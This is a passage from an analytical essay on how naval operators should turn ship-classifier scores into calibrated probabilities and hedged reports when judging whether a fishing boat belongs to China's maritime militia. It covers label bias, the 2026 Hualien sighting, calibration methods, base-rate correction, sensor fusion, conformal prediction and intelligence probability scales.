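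Showing that a boat belongs to the militia does not by itself make the Chinese state legally responsible for its actions. *Is China Responsible for Its Maritime Militia's Internationally Wrongful Acts?* attributes much of the difficulty of establishing responsibility to China's refusal to publish a list of its militia vessels or their crews.

### What a classifier learns from these labels

Developers train a classifier on examples whose labels they treat as correct, called ground truth. The ground truth for ship types is good because anyone can check that a picture shows a tanker. For militia status, it consists largely of lists like AMTI's.

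Suppose a developer has a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs labelled militia, and 150 of them show boats that do not work for the state. Those mistakes would probably fall mostly on large steel trawlers that spent time near a disputed reef, because boats are labelled militia on that basis. If the mistakes were random, a classifier with enough data could still learn which features go with militia service, although its scores would move towards the middle. With the more likely pattern, it could learn the labelling rule perfectly, agree with every label in the test set, and still be wrong about 15% of the boats it calls militia. Neither testing the classifier nor calibrating its scores against the test labels would reveal the problem, because those labels come from the same rule.

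The civilian examples have the opposite problem. They are Hainan boats that AMTI left off its list, and some may be militia boats whose AIS signals were too weak for satellites to detect. Let p be the true share of militia among boats that look a certain way, and suppose the list includes a random fraction c of militia boats and no civilian boats. Then only a share cp of the boats that look that way will be labeled militia. If p is 80% and c is 60%, that share is 48%, and a classifier that faithfully reproduced its training labels would score a probable militia boat below one half. So bad labels can push a score up or down, and without an independent check a developer may not know which has happened.

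The photographs may also mislead a classifier. Poling and colleagues identified 103 militia vessels at Whitsun Reef, which supplied most of their 122 high-confidence cases. A classifier trained on pictures of that gathering might learn to recognise boats tied up in rows on calm water, which would be little help in identifying a lone trawler under way.

Some boats also change roles. AMTI found several listed boats that seemed to do real fishing, far from any disputed reef, and concluded that some Hainan crews are civilians who spend only part of their time on militia tasks. A photograph of such a boat hauling in its nets would still carry the militia label in the training set.

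A score from such a classifier supports, at most, the claim that the contact resembles boats on a particular list. That is worth telling a commander, and an operator who says it in those words claims less than one who calls the contact "militia".

### The boat off Hualien

The August 2026 sighting east of Taiwan shows how the four claims can be confused with one another in practice. No one disputed the boat's type or name. Apex Aviation, a flight-training and charter company that also flies its own surveillance patrols, had radar screenshots, infrared images and AIS data, and Taiwanese officials confirmed the name, *Minfudingyu* 07902. The sensor data also showed the boat near a coast guard cutter and a research ship.

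Apex and a senior official had both called the boat a militia vessel, but neither explained publicly how they knew. The official, who spoke anonymously, added that the authorities were already tracking its fleet, according to *China militia boat spotted for first time off Taiwan's east coast* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Two weeks later Taiwan's coast guard was more cautious, saying that the boat showed the "characteristics" of militia activity and had gone on a priority watchlist, according to MarineLink.

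Poling and colleagues wrote their criteria for the South China Sea, but the criteria are also useful here. None of the published accounts cites a Chinese source that names the boat as militia, and the boat spent one day off Hualien rather than weeks loitering at a disputed reef. The remaining evidence is the vessels it accompanied and its unusual location, which another official described as an area that Chinese vessels seldom use. Those are supporting indicators, so on the public evidence the boat belongs on the "likely" list. The government may well have better evidence that it cannot publish.

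It is also unclear how many independent sources there were. In *路透：中國民兵船「首現」花蓮外海 民間蒼鷹計畫實現「全社會韌性」*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, 吳賜山 (2026) noted that an unnamed coast guard official had told the Taipei Times on 27 August that a militia fishing boat was escorting the same research ship. That account did not name the boat or mention Hualien. If it was the same boat, the coast guard suspected it well before Apex's findings became public. But nothing published shows whether Apex reached its conclusion separately. If Apex based its conclusion on the coast guard's, the two provide only one piece of evidence.

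The label spread faster than these doubts. Within about a day of the Reuters report, the US State Department was urging Beijing to stop pressuring Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *US urges China to stop pressuring Taiwan after militia vessel spotted* (2026). The coast guard's more careful wording came out two weeks later.

Accounts of the boat's intentions conflict. One official said it was operating "in coordination with Chinese coast guard maritime harassment drills", and that the purpose of militia boats is harassment. Honor Hung, Apex's defence director, said that the three vessels were spread over a radius of about 10 nautical miles, and that one surveillance flight could not determine their missions or whether they were coordinating. Hung's account is more reliable on what the flight itself could show. The official may have had intercepted messages or weeks of tracking, but by citing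 the general purpose of militia boats, the official inferred what one crew was doing from the organisation it belongs to.

That inference is shaky. CIMSEC's *China’s Maritime Militia and Fishing Fleets*, a primer for naval staffs, describes the militia's coordination with China's navy and coast guard as "loose and diffuse" at best. Luo and Panter note that in the 2000s China's provincial military districts had trouble tracking and controlling their registered militia boats. AMTI found that most of the subsidised Spratly boats now sit idle at anchor, while a smaller professional fleet patrols the most contested reefs.

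What a vessel does is better evidence of its intent than which group it belongs to. Shephard reported that on 9 October 2026 a militia vessel launched 22 small boats near a Philippine-held position in the South China Sea. A camera can record a launch like that, or a trawler turning across a patrol ship's bow, but it cannot record the crew's orders, and its footage gives only a hint of what they will do next.

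### Reporting at the level the evidence supports

Sonar crews have long had to report contacts that they could only partly identify. Mansell (1997), in *A Target Classification Decision Aid*, described Horizon, prototype software to help submariners combine uncertain evidence. Mansell listed four levels at which a crew can describe a contact:

1. general classification, such as "submarine";
2. the type of vessel and its operating condition;
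3. its nationality and class, such as "Canadian Oberon class";
4. the individual unit, such as the submarine *Onondaga*.

The crew choose the level based on the quality of their information and the operational conditions, and they move to a finer level as they get more evidence. For the invented trawler, a fair report at the second level would be "trawler, stationary, no nets in the water". Its length and build might suggest that it is Chinese, but a third-level report would be a guess until someone reads a name or a flag.

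Mansell's scheme suits warships, because a crew that identifies the unit also knows whom it serves. With a fishing boat, an operator can reach the scheme's finest level of identification and still not know whom it serves. Taiwan's coast guard, for example, had the *Minfudingyu*'s full name and number but kept using the word "suspected". A report on a trawler therefore needs separate entries for attribution and intent, and the correct entry for either will often be "not determined".

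Software can choose how specific an identification to report. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) describes a method that arranges the possible identities in a tree, from broad categories down to specific types. It calculates probabilities for the most specific types first, then moves up one level at a time, measuring how much information each step loses and stopping before the loss exceeds a set limit. In an invented example, the evidence gives 35% to a stern trawler, 33% to a pair trawler, 27% to a falling-net vessel and 5% to everything else. Reporting "fishing vessel" would be right 95% of the time, compared with 35% for "stern trawler". For the same reason, a system that cannot separate militia trawlers from working ones should report "trawler".

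### "Unknown" and "evenly split"

A probability of 50% can mean that an operator has no evidence about a trawler's crew, or that the operator has good evidence on both sides, such as nets in the water and a uniformed man on deck. One photograph could settle the matter in the first case but probably not in the second.

Belief functions, which Mansell and Farrell both use, keep these situations apart. An analyst has a total of 1 to distribute, called mass, and can assign some of it to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose an analyst sets aside the classifier's score for the invented trawler and judges the other evidence, putting 0.4 on militia, 0.1 on fishing and 0.5 on "either". Three numbers follow:

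- Belief in militia is the mass that points specifically to militia, 0.4.
- Plausibility is all the mass that does not rule militia out, 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.
- The betting probability divides the uncommitted mass equally, giving 0.4 + 0.5/2 = 0.65.

With no evidence, the full mass of 1 would be assigned to "either", so belief would be 0, plausibility 1 and the betting probability 0.5. With strong evidence on each side, each side would have a mass of 0.5, and all three numbers would be 0.5. The gap between belief and plausibility shows the analyst how much is still unknown.

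The betting probability is the number to compare with an action threshold. With the invented figures used earlier, a betting probability of 0.65 would justify shadowing the trawler but not publicly naming it as militia. Because the plausibility is 0.9, better evidence could still raise the betting probability past the 80% needed for naming.

The equal split is a weak point because it depends on how the designer drew up the list of classes. If the designer divided the fishing class into trawlers and falling-net vessels, "either" would cover three classes. Militia would then receive only a third of the 0.5, and its betting probability would fall to about 0.57 with no new evidence about the boat. A base rate for the area would be a better way to divide the uncommitted mass, if a reliable one were available.

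The same arithmetic can account for an operator's doubts about a source. Horizon used three grades, "certain", "probable" and "possible", which moved 0%, 20% and 40% of a source's mass to the uncommitted set. If the masses above came from a "probable" source, they would become 0.32, 0.08 and 0.6. Belief would fall to 0.32 and plausibility would rise to 0.92, but the betting probability would fall only from 0.65 to 0.62.

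Farrell's article also covers a problem common in crowded waters. When two boats cross, the radar can lose track of which is which, and the system may attach evidence about one to the other. Suppose that before the crossing one boat had mass 0.9 on militia and 0.1 on fishing, and the other had 0.1 on militia and 0.9 on fishing. Farrell's rule then gives both boats 0.09 on militia, 0.09 on fishing and 0.82 on "either". Keeping the old labels would risk shadowing the wrong boat, and resetting both to "unknown" would discard the knowledge that one of them is probably militia. If a later photograph shows that one boat is fishing, the system can infer that the other is probably militia.

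Farrell prefers this model to ordinary probability because it can represent the possibility that none of the listed classes is right. In the standard example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a migraine, another is 99% sure of allergies, and each gives a stroke 1%. Combining their opinions in the usual way makes a stroke certain, since it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has excluded. Farrell's model assigns 0.9999 to "none of these" and 0.0001 to a stroke.

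The example is less decisive than it seems, because the absurd result depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each had given it 0.1%, and the three conditions were equally common to begin with, the usual method would put the probability of a stroke at about 5%. Farrell's betting probability also makes a stroke certain, because it divides by the mass not assigned to "none of these". That remaining mass is only 0.0001 here. The system preserves the warning only if it displays the "none of these" mass alongside the betting probability. At sea, a large "none of these" mass could mean that two sensors are looking at different boats, or that the vessel is of a kind the system has never seen.

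The practical objection to such intervals is that few users understand them. Mansell wanted operators to be able to use Horizon without understanding its mathematics, but conceded that this was still a goal and that they would need some training to assign mass correctly. Farrell considered the raw masses unsuitable for an overloaded user who has to decide quickly. An officer who sees "0.4 to 0.9" may take the midpoint, or think that the trawler's chance of being militia varies between those values. If the display shows only the 0.4 belief that the trawler is militia, the officer may conclude that it is probably fishing, although the same evidence gives fishing a belief of just 0.1.

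## Turning a classifier's score into a probability

The trawler's score of 0.91 looks like a probability because of how the software produces it. For each class, a typical classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, that can be of any size. It then converts the logits into scores with a formula called softmax:

score for class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Softmax makes the scores positive and has them add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right.

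Training pushes the scores some way towards that match. The usual training method gives the classifier a penalty of −ln(score it gave the correct class), which is large for a confident mistake. But a large network can learn to label every training picture correctly, and after that it can lower the penalty only by moving its scores closer to 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a network whose scores became less reliable in this way. Late in training, its error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but its penalty on them rose.

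### Checking scores against outcomes

A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the contacts it scores at 0.7 belong to the class, and likewise for every other score. To check this, a developer needs validation contacts, which are vessels of known identity that the classifier did not see in training. The developer groups them by score and counts how many in each group belong to the class.

Suppose the classifier on the invented patrol ship has 100 validation contacts, half of them militia:

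| Average militia score | Contacts | Militia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 0.30 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.91 | 20 | 14 | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points form a flatter line, too low at high scores and too high at low ones, so the classifier is overconfident in both directions. Of the 20 contacts that scored about as high as the trawler, 14 (70%) were militia. With so few contacts, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

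Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share_b − score_b|

For each band b, n_b is the number of contacts in it, n is the total, and the vertical bars mean the size of the gap regardless of sign. Here the ECE is (0.21 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.21)/5 = 0.124, or 12.4%. The ECE depends on how the developer draws the bands, and it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Because it is an average, it can be small even when there is a large error in the few high scores that would lead a commander to act.

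The Brier score avoids bands altogether:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the score for contact i, and y_i is 1 if the contact is militia and 0 if it is not. A lower Brier score is better. If every contact's score equaled its band's average, the Brier score would be 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every contact a 50% probability.

Replacing each score with its band's share lowers the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.23, because the corrected classifier still separates militia boats from fishing boats poorly. Real data can show the same pattern. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) corrected a rain forecaster and cut its ECE from 8.9% to 0.8%, but its Brier score improved only from 0.153 to 0.142. A buyer who asks only for a low ECE could therefore get a classifier that assigns 50% to every contact.

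### Temperature scaling

Reading the 70% straight from the table relies on just 20 contacts. Temperature scaling uses all 100 to fit a single number:

1. Run the classifier on the validation contacts and record the logits.
2. Pick a number T, the temperature, and divide every logit by it before applying softmax, so that the score becomes exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).
3. Add up the penalty, −ln(score of the correct class), over all the validation contacts, and adjust T until the total is as low as possible.
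4. Keep that T for every new contact.

A T above 1 pulls the scores towards an even split, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. Dividing every logit by T does not change which is largest, so the classifier's labels and accuracy stay the same.

With two classes, the method divides the log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), by T. For the invented contacts, the best T is about 2.6. A score of 0.91 has log-odds of 2.31. Dividing by 2.6 gives 0.89, which converts back to a probability of 71%, close to the 70% in the table.

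Guo and colleagues found that this simple method usually beat more elaborate ones. On a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of a small validation set. A navy with only a few hundred reliably identified militia boats would run the same risk, so it should prefer the simple method.

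Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T, so it can fix only one kind of error. With two classes, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so the method cannot correct for a patrol area with far fewer militia boats than the validation set.

### What newer models do

Calibration has changed as neural networks have changed. In 2005 researchers found neural networks fairly well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found the larger networks of 2017 overconfident, typically with an ECE between 4% and 10%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the best image models of the time were more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones.

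Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that more recent image models give scores that are too low, rather than too high, on photographs like those they were trained on. A score of 0.91 from such a model may mean that the label is correct more than 91% of the time. ConvNeXt, for example, had an expected calibration error of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. The pattern did not hold reliably on four sets of medical images, which had fewer examples and uneven class sizes. Ship recognition probably resembles the medical case more, so a developer should check whether a model's scores are too high or too low before correcting them.

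Some newer systems, called vision-language models, can answer questions about a picture in words, and an operator might ask one how sure it is. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested the confidence that these models state. Most were systematically overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 25% in most settings. Models built to reason about images did better.

Language models answering text questions show a similar fault. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, a model guessed a person's age at death from only their sex and minimum age, then estimated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the true age.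 For one year either side, the models estimated 34%, but the true figure was just under 10%. If this pattern carries over to images, a model's stated confidence would be least reliable for hard images, such as a distant trawler in haze.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on four-option questions. The Brier scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 that comes from guessing and saying 25%. The best two were about level with a single human volunteer, who scored 0.105. Stronger models have since replaced many of the ones tested, but a ship may well have to run a small model on its own computers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

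None of these studies used photographs of ships, but their results are a reason to test any such model on identified vessels before showing its confidence to an officer.

### The trawler's score, corrected

The 70% from the validation contacts applies where half the contacts are militia. Suppose only 10% of the contacts in the ship's patrol area are militia.

In the validation set, 14 of the 50 militia boats (28%) and 6 of the 50 civilian boats (12%) scored near 0.91. A score near 0.91 is therefore 28/12 = 2.33 times as common among militia boats as among civilian ones. This likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, regardless of how many militia boats are in the area.

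Now take 1,000 contacts from the patrol area, 100 of them militia. About 28 of the militia boats would score near 0.91, and so would about 108 of the 900 civilian boats. Of those 136 contacts, 28 are militia, which is 21%. In terms of odds, the calculation takes one line:

odds of militia = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio = (1/9) × 2.33 = 0.26, or 21%

With more than two classes, the general version multiplies each class's calibrated probability by its share of contacts in the new area, divides by its share in the validation set, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *MASH-Bench* (2026) credits the method to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues. The share used as the divisor has to come from the contacts used for calibration, because the training set may have a different mix of classes.

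The uncertainty in the 70% carries over to the patrol area, where its interval of 48% to 85% becomes 9% to 40%. The width changes because a different base rate leaves an error in log-odds the same size but can shrink or stretch it as a probability, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows.

In another area, where 60% of contacts are militia, the same score gives odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or a probability of 78%, with a range of about 58% to 90%.

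| | Probability of militia | Shadow (10%) | Name publicly (80%) | Disabling fire (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 91% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Area with 10% militia | 21% (9 to 40%) | Yes | No | No |
| Area with 60% militia | 78% (58 to 90%) | Yes | Just short | No |

The corrected figures justify shadowing the trawler in both areas, but not naming it as militia in either. In the area where 10% are militia, even the top of the range is far below the threshold for naming. In the area where 60% are militia, the threshold falls inside the range, so more validation contacts or another look at the trawler could change the decision. An officer who treated the score of 0.91 as a probability would have accused a vessel that, in the first area, is probably a fishing boat.

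Both steps of the correction matter. An officer who adjusted the raw score of 0.91 for the base rate without calibrating it first would get 53% in the first area, more than double the correct probability.

### What breaks the correction

The arithmetic assumes that only the mix of vessels differs between the validation set and the patrol area. Militia boats must look the same to the classifier as they did in validation, and so must civilian boats. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the inputs change.

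Weather changes a classifier's inputs. Hekler and colleagues blurred and otherwise degraded photographs at five levels of severity and found that corrections fitted on clean photographs helped less as the severity increased. For one model, every correction they tried made the scores worse at the two most severe levels. A temperature fitted in clear daylight may therefore make the scores worse in fog.

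A new sensor can do more damage to a classifier. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) studied six models that sort satellite radar images into cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They tested the models on images from a satellite the models weren't trained on. One model trained on images from the European Sentinel-1 satellite was right 64.5% of the time on images from China's Gaofen-3, but it labelled almost everything a cargo ship, and cargo ships made up 64.5% of the new images. It recognised 0.3% of the fishing vessels and none of the tankers. All six models recognised fewer than 1% of the fishing vessels when moved from Sentinel-1 to Gaofen-3.

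Knowing the true base rate does not help in such a case. *MASH-Bench* describes a classifier of mass-shooting risk that its developers moved to a second source of records. They corrected its scores using the exact mix of cases there, but the classifier still missed every case in the highest risk class because its scores no longer carried any information to reweight.

The loss of calibration can be just as abrupt. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a signal, read from inside video-language models, meant to show whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer. Its ECE was 10% to 14% on familiar material and 81% on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the signal was right 14% of the time with the old cut-off and 87% with a new one. The signal was still useful, but setting the new cut-off required labelled examples from the new setting.

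The base rate is often a guess, too, and last year's figure can be badly out of date, as it would have been at Fiery Cross Reef. A navy can get a better estimate by thoroughly identifying a sample of local contacts. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a medical version of this method, which shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds until the average matches the share of positive cases in the sample. The method works only once the true answers are known, and the sample has to be large. If a patrol identified 100 contacts and found 10 militia, the 95% interval for the base rate would be about 6% to 17%, and that uncertainty alone would put the trawler's probability anywhere from 12% to 33%.

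A model not trained for the task has no known starting mix of classes. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) estimates one by averaging the model's predictions over a set of examples. The estimate gets worse as the model's calibration does.

When nobody trusts the base rate, an officer can instead calculate how common militia boats would have to be to justify each action. With a likelihood ratio of 2.33, shadowing the trawler is justified if more than about 5% of local contacts are militia, and naming it only if more than 63% are. Officers can often agree on whether the local share is above or below such a threshold without agreeing on the share itself.

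Deception is harder to allow for because the other side can react. A classifier that uses AIS will treat a faked broadcast as evidence. If militia crews learned that trailing nets makes a boat look civilian and started doing it, every probability that relied on nets would be out of date, even though the sensors and the number of militia boats had not changed.

### Adding a second source

If two sources err independently, the officer can combine them by multiplying the base-rate odds by both likelihood ratios.

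The drone that looked for nets would see them behind 60% of civilian trawlers and 10% of militia boats. The likelihood ratio of militia to civilian is 10/60, or about 0.17, if it sees nets and 90/40 = 2.25 if it sees none. In the area where 10% are militia, the trawler has a 21% probability of being militia before the flight. If the drone sees no nets, the odds become (1/9) × 2.33 × 2.25 = 0.58, or a probability of 37%. If it sees nets, the probability falls to 4%, below the threshold for shadowing. The flight therefore affects whether to shadow the trawler, which it did not when the probability was 85%.

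NATO has used this approach for aircraft. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider described a prototype they built for a German air-control centre around a draft NATO standard, STANAG 4162, and presented in 2000. Each source has a table, prepared in advance, that gives the probability of each of its reports for each kind of object. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* calls this table a source probability matrix. The system multiplies the probabilities from all the sources, applies the base rates once, and uses a table of losses to recommend the decision with the lowest expected loss, much as the action thresholds do.

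Stroscher and Schneider reported that imprecise base rates caused no problem as long as the sources were known and informative. That is plausible for aircraft, where evidence can be strong. But with a likelihood ratio of only 2.33, moving the base rate from 10% to 60% raises the trawler's probability from 21% to 78%.

The draft standard has ships and command posts exchange likelihoods rather than final probabilities, which avoids counting the base rate twice. If the base rate for militia is 10% and two independent sources each have a likelihood ratio of 2.33, each source alone gives a probability of 21%. The correct combined odds are (1/9) × 2.33 × 2.33 = 0.60, or a probability of 38%. A system that multiplied the odds from the two reported probabilities would get 6%, which is below the base rate even though both sources favored militia.

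Counting the same evidence twice is the more tempting error. Suppose the operator looks at the photograph that the classifier used, thinks the hull looks like a militia boat's, and adds this as a second source with a ratio of 2.33. The probability rises from 21% to 38% without any new information. In the area where 60% are militia, it rises from 78% to 89%, past the threshold for naming. The same error occurs if the classifier has already used the vessel's AIS silence or loitering and the operator then adds them by hand, or if the base rate comes from a count of large trawlers loitering near reefs, because that count already includes the loitering.

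If something that misleads one source would also mislead the other, the safest course is to use only the stronger one. A developer with enough identified contacts that both sources observed can instead measure how often the two reports occur together in each class, and use one ratio for the pair. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to be misled together. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026), for example, examines how to match AIS tracks with radio signals that satellites detect, which could provide a check on vessels that broadcast false positions.

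### Warnings about unfamiliar contacts

A classifier trained only on cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels will give a dredger one of those three labels, possibly with a high score. An out-of-distribution warning is a separate signal meant to flag a contact unlike the training examples.

Awais and colleagues tested such warnings by leaving one class out of training and measuring the chance that a vessel of the missing class gets a stronger warning than a vessel of a known class. Random guessing would score 50%. The simplest warning is a low top score. When fishing vessels were left out of training on the Gaofen-3 set, the best of the six models scored 42% with this warning, so it tended to be more confident about the vessels it had never seen. On the Sentinel-1 set, the same warning reached 75% for fishing vessels.

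Measuring how far a vessel's image lies from the average of each known class worked better overall, reaching 88% for tankers in one set but only 48% in the other. It was also poor at catching ordinary mistakes among the known classes. A ship's crew could treat a distance warning as a reason not to trust the score, but the absence of a warning is little reassurance.

Running several types of model and checking whether they disagree can also provide a warning. Rowe (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, trained eight types of model on AIS tracks from US coastal waters and then altered the data by varying amounts. Data that fools one type of model seldom fools the others, so disagreement can expose manipulation. Some models' accuracy dropped sharply, but a random forest's fell only from 100% to 99.7%. The 100% is suspiciously high for real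 ship tracks, and the model may have been tested on data much like its training data. Military ships were among the hardest to classify, and the data included few of them.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if all eight were trained on the same list of suspected militia boats, they would all repeat its errors.

Disagreement between sensors has similar value and similar limits. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) report sea trials in which a system combining AIS, radar and cameras was harder to deceive than systems relying on one sensor. Coordinated deception of several sensors could still fool a basic version of the combined system. The researchers added further defences and a confidence score that falls when a contact looks manipulated.

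### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It gives a list of classes that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, and it needs no assumption that the scores are any good. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and collect n labelled contacts that the classifier did not train on, say 500.
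2. For each one, compute 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the correct class. The result is large when the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the 451st. Call it q.
4. For a new contact, list every class with a score of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.93, the list includes any class that scores 0.07 or more. The trawler scores 0.91 for militia and 0.09 for civilian, so its list is "militia or civilian". The classifier's past errors were bad enough that neither class can be ruled out at this level.

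If the new contacts come from the same mix and conditions as the 500, the list is guaranteed to contain the right class between 90% and 90% + 1/(n + 1) of the time. This guarantee is an average over all contacts and does not apply to any single contact or class. In waters where 90% of vessels are civilian, a system that always answered "civilian" would be right 90% of the time and would miss every militia boat.

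Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found a mild form of this in photographs of skin, reported in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. The lists met the overall guarantee but contained the right answer too seldom for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and too often for ordinary moles. They also point out that a list can give little information when there are only two classes. A system can reach 90% by giving the right single answer 80% of the time, a wrong one 10% of the time and both classes otherwise. It can also reach 90% by answering "both" 90% of the time and being wrong the rest, which would be useless on a patrol ship. The 90% guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists with only one class.

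The guarantee fails when conditions shift, for the same reasons that the probability correction does. Suppose the lists contain the right answer for 98% of militia boats and 82% of civilian ones. Average coverage is then 90% where half the contacts are militia but 84% where 10% are, and nothing on the screen would show the drop. Mehrtens and colleagues saw coverage fall when they changed the mix of classes and when they moved a tumour detector to images from other hospitals. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage there.

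Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduce the loss of coverage without new labels by having the classifier label the new data and allowing for its errors. This makes the lists of possible classes longer, and with two classes a longer list always means "both".

A developer can also calibrate each class separately, so that the 90% holds for both militia boats and civilian boats. A change in the base rate then doesn't affect the 90%, but fog or a new camera still can. Calibrating this way requires a good number of images of reliably identified militia boats, taken in the conditions where the ship will patrol, which are the hardest examples for a navy to get.

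## Putting the probability into words

The invented trawler's corrected probability of being militia is 21% where a tenth of local contacts are militia and 78% where six in ten are. Someone on the patrol ship has to tell the commander the probability, probably with a word such as "possible" or "likely". Intelligence services have argued about these words since the 1950s, and a navy can adopt their standards and learn from their mistakes.

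### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that approved the estimate, and he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members, the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, although they had all agreed to the same sentence.

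Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to attach odds to 11 common phrases, but gave up because intelligence evidence was never good enough to separate 11 levels. They started again from the numbers and settled on a chart with five bands. The chart never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general idea of the odds and should not pretend otherwise.

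Kent wanted writers to use "possible" only for things that are neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds nobody can estimate. By that rule, an operator who reports a "possible militia vessel" says almost nothing, since nearly any trawler could be one. Photo-interpreters, whose work is the closest to identifying ships from pictures, used the word differently. For them, "possible" meant that the named function was more likely than the others they had considered, while "suspect" meant that the evidence was too thin for any firm identification. A naval operator who marks a track "suspect" is calling it potentially hostile. Someone in the operations room could therefore read "suspect" in a photo analyst's caption as a warning of hostility when the analyst meant only that the evidence was thin.

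Writers also pile one hedge on another, as in "we believe it is likely." On Kent's chart, "we believe" and "likely" each stand for about 75%, so a reader who multiplied them would get 56%. Kent thought only "likely" should count. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on research suggesting that listeners average such terms, which would give 75% here. The reader may thus reach the figure Kent wanted, but the extra hedge adds nothing.

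### The official scales

American analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", and its current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). NATO's scale comes from its doctrine on intelligence procedures, *AJP-2.1*.

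| Kent (1964) | US | UK | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to under 100% | Highly likely, over 90% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% | Likely, 60–90% |
| | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% | |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to under 50% | Even chance, 40–60% |
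| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% |
| | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% | |
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, over 0% to about 5% | Highly unlikely, under 10% |

The US directive also offers a second set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely", and strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. Technical amendments since 2015 have dealt with analyst training and the official who handles complaints, and have not changed the bands. The British text dates from March 2025. A standards catalogue lists the June 2016 edition of the NATO doctrine as inactive, so a staff should check which edition is in force before copying the bands.

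The scales differ enough to matter in a combined force. A British analyst calls an 85% probability "highly likely", but an officer who looks the phrase up in NATO's table will take it to mean over 90%. A 15% probability is "very unlikely" on the American scale, "highly unlikely" on the British and "unlikely" on NATO's. A 57% probability is "likely" on the American and British scales but an "even chance" on NATO's.

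### The trawler in each scale

| Scale | 21% | Words across its range, 9 to 40% | 78% | Words across its range, 58 to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | Probably not | Almost certainly not to probably not | Probable | Chances about even to almost certain |
| US | Unlikely | Very unlikely to unlikely | Likely | Likely to very likely |
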